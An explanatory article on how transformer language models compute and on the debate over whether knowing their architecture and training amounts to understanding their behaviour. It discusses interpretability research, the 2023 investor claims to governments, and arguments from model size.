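# Interpreting large language models from their architecture: what a transformer's operations reveal about its behaviour

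## What a transformer computes, and what can be known about it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by running the program repeatedly, which can generate text of any length. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017.

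Engineers know every addition and multiplication that a transformer carries out, because they wrote the software that does the arithmetic. But an automatic procedure called training, not the engineers, set the billions of numbers that go into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn", in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much someone who knows all the arithmetic can predict about what a model will do, such as whether it will get a new kind of problem right or comply with a harmful request.

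### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from a text to a set of probabilities for the next token. It begins with a tokenizer, software that cuts the text into fragments called tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The fragments need not mean anything by themselves. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with 359, 71 and 66291.

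Token numbers are only labels, so the model uses each as a row number in a large table, the embedding, and fetches that row. The row is a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and its length $d$ is the width of the model. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the table has 50,257 rows and 12,288 columns, according to IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026). The model also needs to register word order, so the standard design adds a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. In the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the starting vector for the token $w_i$ at position $i$ is

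$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i),$$

where WE is the word embedding and PE the positional encoding.

From here on the model keeps one vector of width $d$ for each token position. Researchers call this set of vectors the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (often abbreviated MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

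$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final stream is therefore the original embedding plus two updates per layer, or 192 updates in a model with 96 layers. Barez and colleagues regard this additive form as one of the main reasons transformers are suited to internal analysis, since it splits the result into contributions from separate parts. The formulas omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors as they enter each part. For any one input, this is close to multiplying by a constant, but the constant changes from input to input.

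Attention is the only step that moves information between token positions. It relies on matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers; multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the old entries. From the vector $x_i$ at each position, three matrices compute a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

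To update position $i$, the model compares its query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of their length:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}.$$

A function called the softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the weights determine how much of each value goes into the update:

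$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Suppose three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The update would consist mostly of the value at the position that scored 2. The sums exclude later positions because a model that has to predict the next token must not have access to it.

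Keller and Eisenmann illustrate what this makes possible with the word "bat". Its starting vector might carry features related to both sport and animals, and attention might remove the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A layer usually contains many such units, called attention heads, each with its own four matrices. They work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs. (Researchers who analyse trained models often multiply $W_Q$ with $W_K$, and $W_O$ with $W_V$, and study the products.)

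The feed-forward network works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to one with more entries, four times $d$ in GPT-3, and $W_2$ maps the result back to $d$ entries. A simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied between the two. The original transformer used one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without $\sigma$, the network could do no more than a single matrix multiplication. Barez and colleagues report that attention mostly routes and combines information in trained models, while feed-forward networks often transform features and retrieve facts. These roles are findings about what training tends to produce and do not follow from the formulas.

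After the last of the $L$ layers, the model takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. A second softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

Whoever runs the model sets the temperature, $T$. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The forward pass ends with these probabilities and involves no randomness, so the same weights and the same text give the same probabilities. On real chips the last digits can vary, because summing rounded numbers in a different order can change the result. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes software that makes its model's results reproducible bit for bit. The program then picks a token, usually at random according to the probabilities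 and often after discarding the unlikely ones. It can also take the top token every time, in which case, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, the output is as deterministic as the forward pass.

The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole pass again on the longer text, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes roughly five hundred passes. Many current models write out a chain of thought before the answer, and that text becomes input to every later pass. Repeating the pass allows more sequential steps than a single pass can carry out with its fixed number of layers.

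### Counting the parameters

The numbers inside the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. For a standard transformer their total depends almost entirely on the number of layers $L$ and the width $d$. When the widths of the heads add up to $d$, as they do in GPT-3, the query, key, value and output matrices of all heads in a layer stack up into four squares of $d \times d$, which makes $4d^2$ numbers. The two feed-forward matrices measure $4d \times d$ and $d \times 4d$ and hold another $8d^2$. Hence

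$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2.$$

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the rule gives $12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2$, or about 173.9 billion parameters. The embedding table adds 618 million, and the total rounds to the usual figure of 175 billion. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 350 gigabytes, which IBM notes is small enough to fit on a high-end laptop's drive.

GPT-3 is now a historical example. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. Moonshot AI's page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3.

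Large models have moved away from the standard transformer layer. Many now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many small feed-forward networks and a routing step selects a few of them for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from Kimi K3's published configuration, that the model has 93 layers and 896 experts, of which 16 run for any one token, so each token uses only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. In 69 of the 93 layers, attention uses a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, which takes less computation. DeepSeek-AI has also changed the residual stream, which in DeepSeek-V4 consists of several parallel vectors per position that the model mixes between layers. The company still describes the design as a transformer. Something proved or observed about the textbook version may therefore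 need checking before anyone applies it to a current model.

### What training does

Training starts from random weights. The procedure takes a passage that a person wrote, runs a forward pass on its opening and looks up the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is $-\log p$. If the model gave the right token one chance in a hundred, the loss is 4.6, and if it gave it one chance in two, the loss is 0.7. Calculus then shows, for each weight, whether a slightly larger or a slightly smaller value would have reduced the loss, and the procedure moves all of them a little in the better direction:

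$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,(-\log p),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $\eta$ for the size of the step. In IBM's account, an untrained model might complete "Practice makes" with "pancakes". After enough small corrections it produces "perfect". The amount of text is enormous, and DeepSeek-AI trained the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on 33 trillion tokens.

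Keller and Eisenmann list further rounds of training that use examples of instructions and good responses, use the preferences of human raters, or make models better at working through problems step by step. In each round, people choose the data, the scoring rule and the method of correction, and the procedure then finds the weights. IBM observes that nothing in GPT-3's scoring rule favoured an internal arrangement people could follow. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones to process every user's text.

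### Five things one might know

A statement such as "we know how the model works" can refer to at least five different objects.

| Object | What it is | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The fixed list of operations and how they connect, including sizes such as $L$ and $d$ | Engineers choose it before training |
| Weights | The numbers that the operations use, the same for every input | Training sets them, using data and a scoring rule that engineers choose |
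| Activations | The intermediate numbers that arise on one particular input | The run produces them afresh each time |
| Learned algorithm | The procedure, described more abstractly than single multiplications, by which the trained weights turn inputs into outputs | Training produces it along with the weights; nobody writes it down |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs across all the inputs it may meet, including rare ones | Architecture and weights together, acting on whatever people type in, plus the random choice of tokens |

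We can easily have one of these without the next. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, so anyone can look up "dog" and find that its row begins 0.06, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, −0.04. For GPT-3, outsiders know only that such a row exists and has 12,288 entries. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many leading systems do not release the weights, which leaves outsiders little to study except behaviour.

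Weights and activations are easy to confuse because the model uses some activations as it uses weights, to transform other vectors. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) calls the weights static parameters and calls these activations, which the model computes from the current input, dynamic parameters. The keys and values of attention are dynamic parameters, and their number grows in proportion to the length of the text. In GPT-3, each additional token adds $2 \times 96 \times 12{,}288$ of them, or about 2.4 million. A complete list of the weights therefore leaves out some of the numbers by which the model multiplies during a run.

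The learned algorithm is the hardest of the five to identify. The weights of a model that completes "48 + 27 =" with "75" might implement column addition with a carry, something closer to a lookup in a stored table, or a mixture of rough estimation and exact last digits. These different algorithms could all give the same answers on every sum that anyone has tried. Similarly, Giunti and Garavaglia prove that two ways of organising attention, one that masks out later tokens and one that needs no mask, give identical outputs on every input.

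Tests can sample only a tiny fraction of a model's behaviour. GPT-3's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still more sensible ones than any laboratory could test.

### Marr's three levels

The distinction between a system's arithmetic and its algorithm predates language models. In 1982, the computational neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels: the problem it solves (the computational, or task, level), the representations and procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical or software form in which that procedure runs (the implementation level).

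A hand-written chess program shows the difference between a task, an algorithm and an implementation. The task is to output, for any position, a legal move that gives the best chance of winning. The algorithm might be to list the legal moves, list the opponent's replies to each, continue to a depth of six moves, score every resulting position by counting the pieces, and choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The implementation is this procedure written in C and run on a particular processor. A programmer could rewrite the program in another language without changing the algorithm, or replace the search with a lookup in a database of past games without changing the task. Anyone can read the algorithm in the source code, where a function probably has a name like "legal moves", because the programmer had the algorithm in mind before writing the code.

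What belongs on each level is less obvious for a language model. Ku and colleagues treat the task as the level people understand best, because engineers define the training objective explicitly. But a user who wants a contract translated has set the model a different task from the training objective. Ku and colleagues place the weights and artificial neurons at the level of implementation, and stress that the model learns its algorithms in training rather than having them defined in advance. Keller and Eisenmann use "algorithm" both for the series of matrix multiplications, which they call well-defined, and for the procedures that researchers try to find in groups of neurons.

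A third use of "algorithm" refers to the training method. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applied Marr's scheme to an early game-playing network, treating the training method as the algorithm and the network's architecture as part of the implementation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that the levels can also describe the trained model, separately from the process that produced it. So someone who claims to know a language model's algorithm may mean the training method, the matrix arithmetic or the learned algorithm. Engineers know the training method and the matrix arithmetic in full for any model they build.

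Some of the links between the five objects are beyond dispute. The architecture, weights and input together determine the activations and output probabilities, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can compute them. The weights therefore determine what the model will do with every possible text, but that doesn't mean a person can work it out by inspecting them. In the same way, the rules of chess determine which opening move is best, but reading the rules doesn't reveal it. It is still an open question whether the architecture alone reveals anything useful about behaviour, whether anyone can work out the learned algorithm from the weights, and whether knowing that algorithm would be enough to predict how the model responds to an input nobody has tried.

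## The view that we already know how these models work

Some researchers think we already know how language models work and that it is a mistake to call them mysterious. The fullest statement of this view is a preprint, *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks: Mysterianism about Known Mechanism is Mysticism*, by Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) of Radboud University in the Netherlands. Mysterianism is the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, and Guest and colleagues object to the same attitude towards machines that people designed. Their examples include a 2023 open letter that referred to "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, and OpenAI researchers who wrote that year, of language models, that "we do not understand how they work".

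Transformers are a type of artificial neural network. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint about these networks in general, describes them as models that involve "matrix multiplications followed by squashing functions". A squashing function turns any number into one within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

### What the builders know

According to Guest and colleagues, we know three things about any such network. We know its mechanistic structure, because we designed and built it. For a language model, this is the architecture, from the embedding table to the final softmax. We know its functional role, or what it is for, such as completing a text or recognising a face. And we know the mathematical function it is trained to approximate, meaning which output should go with which input. A language model is first trained to predict the next token of the training text. Guest and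 colleagues therefore call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say that nobody knows how these networks work, or that they are black boxes.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) rejects the word "built". It says that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", since training, not an engineer, sets the weights. That is true of the weights, but the premise is about structure, which engineers did choose. Guest and colleagues could add that engineers also know the training procedure, because they programmed the update rule.

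The claim about the mathematical function has a larger gap. A network is trained to approximate a target function, but the function it computes differs from the target wherever the network makes a mistake. Someone can therefore know the target perfectly without knowing where the mistakes are. For language, nobody can write the target as a formula, so engineers have only examples of it, which amount to trillions of tokens.

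### One unit and many

Much of the argument rests on a comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b)}}.$$

Suppose a teacher fits this model to old exam records, with hours of study as the only input, and gets $w = 1$ and $b = -4$. A student who studied for four hours has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one who studied for six hours has an 88 per cent chance. The model is easy to understand because the teacher can explain what each number in it does. For example, $w = 1$ means that every additional hour of study multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

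A single artificial neuron does the same arithmetic if its squashing function is the one above, and a network is many neurons that feed their outputs into one another. If we understand one unit, Guest and colleagues ask, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?" On their view, the additional units are more of the same mechanism, so anyone who understands one unit mechanistically understands them all that way.

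For one part of a transformer the comparison is exact. The last step, which gives every token a score and applies a softmax, is logistic regression with more than two possible outcomes. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the softmax at a temperature of 1 would give the first token the probability

$$\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}},$$

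which has the same form as the exam formula. Attention fits less well, because it multiplies queries by keys and both of these depend on the input, whereas logistic regression multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. But attention is also arithmetic that engineers specified in full, so I doubt this does the argument much harm.

The exam model is also easier to interpret than a network because the teacher decided that its input would stand for hours of study. Most units in a network receive the outputs of other units, and nobody decided what those outputs stand for. This is why critics reply that someone can know the arithmetic without knowing the algorithm the network has learned.

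If the mechanism is old, something else must explain why networks can do so much more than they could in the 1980s. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* attributes the change to data. Researchers had nine thousand data points in 1988, 14 million in 2018 with ImageNet (a collection of labelled pictures), and nearly all the human data on the internet by 2025. Guest and colleagues write, "What we do not understand is the data compressed or stored" inside the model. The data come from the world, much of which we don't understand.

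Daniela Tafani, who paraphrased the argument for the Italian mailing list Nexa, concludes that fitting statistical models to data is not enough for scientific explanation. Whether it is one logistic regression or a billion, a fitted model can show how variables are correlated, but an explanation requires a theory, which the model doesn't supply. The preprint's remark that neural networks "can only but provide correlations" probably makes the same point, though by itself it sounds like a limit on what the models can do. Guest and colleagues use their argument to criticise scientists who replace human participants with neural networks, complaining that these scientists have stopped doing science.

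### Pendulums and databases

Language models keep surprising the people who build them, which is an obvious objection to this view. Guest and colleagues grant that the models are surprising, but they write that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways we cannot predict or control, and that experts understand them nonetheless.

Their pendulum is a double one, with one rod hanging from the end of another. Its equations of motion follow from Newton's laws and fit on a page, but its swings are chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting position soon grows into a large difference in the motion. If an error grew tenfold every second, measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three seconds. Physicists don't conclude from this unpredictability that they don't know how a double pendulum works.

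Guest and colleagues also compare neural networks to databases, since both "exclusively house data". Engineers who write database software know how it stores and retrieves records, even if they have never read one, and a search can still turn up something that astonishes them. Guest and colleagues make a similar comparison between a paper library and a digitised one that readers search through a query language. In both, the documents are worth studying, rather than the paper or the query language.

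The pendulum shows that people can understand a system and still be unable to forecast it, but it is unpredictable for a different reason than a language model is. Nobody can measure a pendulum's starting position exactly, whereas a model's input is a list of whole numbers that anyone can copy without error, and running the model on it again gives the same probabilities. People cannot foresee the result without running the model.

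A participant in the Nexa discussion of *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* objected that pendulums and databases are both understandable and reproducible, while a giant network is understandable but nobody can reproduce it on a home or university computer. That is a fair description of training a large model, but it is less true of running one, since anyone with enough hardware can rerun a model whose weights are public.

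The comparison with databases is also imperfect, because a database keeps its records separate from its search software, and a programmer can read both. A trained network has no list of records to print, and the same weights store the information and determine how the model uses it.

### Why people speak of mystery

Guest and colleagues blame the word "understanding" for what they see as the false belief that we don't know how these models work. They argue that it is not a technical term in these debates, so people who want to sell artificial intelligence can use it to make the models seem mysterious. A model sounds more like a mind when its own makers are said not to understand it than when it is described as a very large regression.

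Guest and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who observed that someone walking around inside a thinking machine would see parts pushing one another but never a perception. They regard this gap between parts and perception as impossible to bridge in principle, "in both engineered and biological systems". If they are right, failing to find thoughts among the weights does not show that we are missing something specific to neural networks.

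Robin Hill, a lecturer at the University of Wyoming, reaches a similar conclusion without blaming marketing. Her *Bigger than a Blackbox* responds to the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who wrote in 2023 that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill gives the example of a network that recognises dogs. People look inside it for a unit that stands for a wet nose or for fur, and when they don't find one, they call the network a mystery. Hill asks why they expected to find one, since people may themselves recognise dogs by gait or by the tilt of the head without being able to say so. Europeans once sorted personalities by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but it would be surprising if a network had units for these. "Meanwhile, we know exactly how deep learning works", she writes, and she calls it a white box whose results don't fit our familiar concepts.

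Some of what researchers have found inside models counts against Hill's diagnosis. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies a book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a 2024 demonstration by the research laboratory Transluce. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the model were ones that usually responded to dates, Bible verses or the attacks of 11 September, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. So at least some of the numbers inside a model correspond to familiar concepts.

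The philosopher Chirimuuta argues more narrowly that neural networks are not literally "black boxes". The phrase ordinarily means a device that gives no indication of how it turns inputs into outputs, and the builders of neural networks know a great deal about their internal workings. Few interpretability researchers would disagree, but they use "understanding" in a technical sense, contrary to what Guest and colleagues suggest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By that definition, the unpredictability that Guest and colleagues concede is a lack of understanding, so much of the disagreement is about which ability should count as understanding.

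### From understanding to confidence

Other people make a stronger claim, that knowing a model's operations gives us reason to be confident about how it will behave. In conversation, they usually say "it is only matrix multiplication" or "it only predicts the next word", then name something the model supposedly cannot or will not do. Guest and colleagues don't argue this way, and their remark about pendulums and databases counts against it.

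The two claims need different evidence. The architecture and the training objective are enough to show that we understand the mechanism in the preprint's sense. To be confident about behaviour, we also have to show how the mechanism leads to particular outputs. "It is only matrix multiplication" doesn't show this, because it is equally true of a model that refuses a harmful request and of one with the same architecture but different weights that complies.

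Appeals to training at least produce testable claims. *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), an essay from the venture capital firm SignalFire, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that models "regurgitate approximately whatever they were trained on". Experiments can support or refute this claim because it is about outputs.

### What investors told governments in 2023

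The claim that we already know how these models work has also reached governments. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and within days the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter of protest. McNamara (2023), one of the signatories, writes in *Open Source AI* that their main worry was that the order's broad definitions would hold back open-source AI. LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen also signed. The Press Herald also lists the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify among the signatories.

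Advocates of safety rules often brought up the "black box" nature of AI models, but the letter stated that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". According to If Anyone Builds It, Andreessen Horowitz later made the same claim to the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. The firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* argues for open-source models on the grounds that academics could not otherwise afford to take part in research, and that Britain needs AI for its national security.

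Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the claim to the US Senate at a forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) told senators that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" and that people could therefore rely on open-source models, but he did not specify the advances.

Casado needed this claim for his open source argument, which is that thousands or millions of people read every line of the code and find its flaws. That works for software that people wrote. A released language model includes some such code, but its behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights, and reading them one by one won't reveal a flaw. The argument applies to models only if someone can explain what the weights do.

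Unlike Guest and colleagues, who deny that there was ever a black box to open, Casado accepts that there was a problem and says that industry has solved it. People who study these models disagreed. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic wrote that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the investors' statement was false.

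*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Casado, one of the people behind the claim, acknowledged under questioning that it was untrue. Carmack, another of them, said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", though he added that he didn't care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book and oppose the firm's whole position, knew of no correction sent to either government. Casado's written statement, including the claim, is still on a Senate website.

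The episode also complicates the idea that mystery sells AI. Investors in the industry told governments that the models were no longer mysterious, because that claim was more useful to them when regulation threatened. People can have a commercial motive for making either claim, so the motive is a poor guide to which one is right.

By June 2026 at least one investor, SignalFire, was making a much more modest claim. It says that researchers completely understand a language model's building blocks, as chemists understand molecules, but still cannot fully explain why a trained model follows certain patterns of behaviour. The firm thinks that people who call the models opaque and people who say nothing about them is opaque can both be right, because the first group is talking about what a model has learned and the second about its parts.

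## The view that the models are too large for that knowledge to help

Other researchers accept that engineers know every operation in a language model, but think this knowledge helps little in practice once a model has billions or trillions of parameters. On the StarTalk podcast in February 2026, a host suggested to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, that people could put whatever biases they wanted into an AI because they write its code. Hinton replied that people write only the code that adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, during training. He said that training produces "a trillion real numbers and nobody quite knows how they work", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026).

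Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025. A food delivery app lets customers leave a tip because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or made a mistake. Someone who looks inside the model sees "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

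Size could prevent understanding in at least three ways. There might be too many numbers for anyone to read, there might be no short description of what they do together, or a single number might mean nothing on its own. People often fail to distinguish these problems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), for example, blames the "sheer inhuman number of variables" behind each word, a phrase that could describe any of the three. The distinction matters because more computing power would help with some of these problems but not others.

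### Too many numbers to read

A person reading one parameter a second, without sleeping, would need about 89,000 years to read the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reading only the 104 billion parameters that Kimi K3 uses for each token would take 3,300 years.

Size alone would stop a person from understanding a model by reading its weights, but a computer could still search them. The hardware that runs a model already reads the weights it needs many times a second. Computing power can therefore overcome the problem of size, provided that someone knows what the computer should look for.

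AI can also help with the reading. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features, or properties of the input that a model represents, in Claude 3 Sonnet. He adds that researchers now use AI systems to label such features. At one a second, a person could read 30 million labels in about a year. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Reading a billion labels at the same rate would take 32 years, which is too long for one person, but a large team could divide the work.

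Another, simpler reply is that people can find out what a model of any size will do with a given text by running it, without reading the weights. People who think size is a serious obstacle answer that a run covers only one input, and someone has to think of that input first. Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. At present, developers can discover that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* makes the same point about records of past runs. Researchers can read out every parameter and activation, but "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", and they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

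### No short description

People can often understand something that is too big to read by finding a short description of it, but a language model may not have one. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) opens with the example of Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. Brevity alone isn't enough for understanding, since copying Brahe's catalogue out in shorthand would also have shortened it.

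Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They write that researchers want a highly detailed description of a model that is also short enough for a person to work with, ideally within short-term memory. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so a one-paragraph description, at less than a kilobyte, would be about a billion times shorter. If a model could be compressed that much, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

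Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is a harsh standard, since engineers understand aircraft with the help of manuals too long for anyone to hold in memory. But even a one-megabyte manual, about as long as two novels, would be a million times shorter than a terabyte of weights.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) explain in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* why the description might have to be long. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similar list for Go, despite the many instruction books. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out others that would improve a player's game a lot. Everyday knowledge is similarly hard to condense. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. None of these facts follows from the others, and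 people know such things about roughly 30,000 categories of objects. A model with the same knowledge has to store it somewhere.

The argument from size applies better to the facts a model stores than to the procedures it uses. A telephone directory is long, but learning to use it takes only a minute. A language model might likewise store an enormous number of facts and use them through a fairly short procedure, although training mixes the two in the same weights.

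Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to prove that size is a permanent obstacle. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives to the answer $y$ when the input is $x$. Let $\ell$ be the length, in bits, of an explanation from which a computer could work out all the model's probabilities for that input. The Kolmogorov complexity $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. Suzuki and Wang prove that

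$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \ \ge\ C(y \mid x) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the answer. The reason is that someone who has the explanation can compute the model's probabilities and use them to design a code in which likely answers are short. The answer $y$ then takes about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation and the coded answer together make up a program that produces $y$, and this program can't be shorter than the shortest one. (The term with $2\log_2$ is the cost of marking where the explanation ends.)

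The explanation therefore has to be long if the right answers are complex and the model predicts them well. Suppose the shortest program for some answer takes 10,000 bits, and the model's probability for the answer corresponds to 2,000 bits. If we ignore the small terms, the explanation needs roughly 8,000 bits, or a thousand characters. Suzuki and Wang conclude that good performance in a complex environment rules out an explanation that is both completely faithful and easy for people to interpret.

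But a thousand characters is only a paragraph. A program can always contain the whole answer and print it, so $C(y \mid x)$, and therefore the bound, is at most slightly more than the answer's length. If a chatbot replies with a page of text, the theorem rules out, at most, explanations shorter than about a page. It doesn't show that an explanation of the chatbot's outputs must be anywhere near as long as its weights.

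*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to the whole model instead. A perfect explanation must be at least as long as the shortest program that does what the model does, so any shorter explanation is wrong on some inputs. This is close to true by definition, and nobody knows the length of that program for any large language model, which could be much shorter than the file of weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites a finding that up to 95 per cent of a network's weights could be predicted from the other 5 per cent. Even so, 5 per cent of a trillion weights would take 1,600 years to read at one per second. The number of parameters may also be a poor measure of complexity. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports a finding by the statistician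 Alicia Curth and her colleagues that adding parameters can make a model either more or less complex.

If no short description exists, every account a person can remember will be wrong about some inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott think these will often be the inputs that matter most, because risks tend to arise in rare cases where simple rules fail. A rule that describes a model correctly on 99.9 per cent of requests is wrong about a million requests in every billion. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Researchers spent months identifying the parts of the model involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly.

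If a network has no short description, more computing power won't find one. An AI system might be able to use a long description, and Lillicrap and Kording mention that perhaps only a superhuman AI could understand such networks. People would then have to trust the AI's conclusions without understanding the model themselves. In the blog post *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, SE Gyges predicts that this problem will get worse as models improve. In a model with nothing wasted, Gyges writes, "the map and the territory are the same size", so the only correct explanation is the whole model.

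### No meaning in a single weight

Gyges points out that each word of a poem written by a language model depends on the whole request, the poem so far, some randomness and the numbers throughout the network. It is therefore hard to credit any one number with a particular word. Hinton described something similar in the brain in an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart (The Singju Post, 2025). He said the concept of a spoon is a "coalition" of neurons that are active together, and most of them are also active for a fork.

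A small example shows how this can make single units unreadable. Suppose a model needs to keep track of how much a text is about sport, $s$, and how much it is about animals, $t$, but its two units have the values

$$u = s + t, \qquad v = s - t.$$

A text about sport ($s = 1$, $t = 0$) and a text about animals ($s = 0$, $t = 1$) both give $u = 1$, so nobody could tell them apart from $u$ alone. But $u + v = 2s$, so the two units together show exactly how much a text is about sport. In a real model, the combinations can involve thousands of units, and there can be more features than units.

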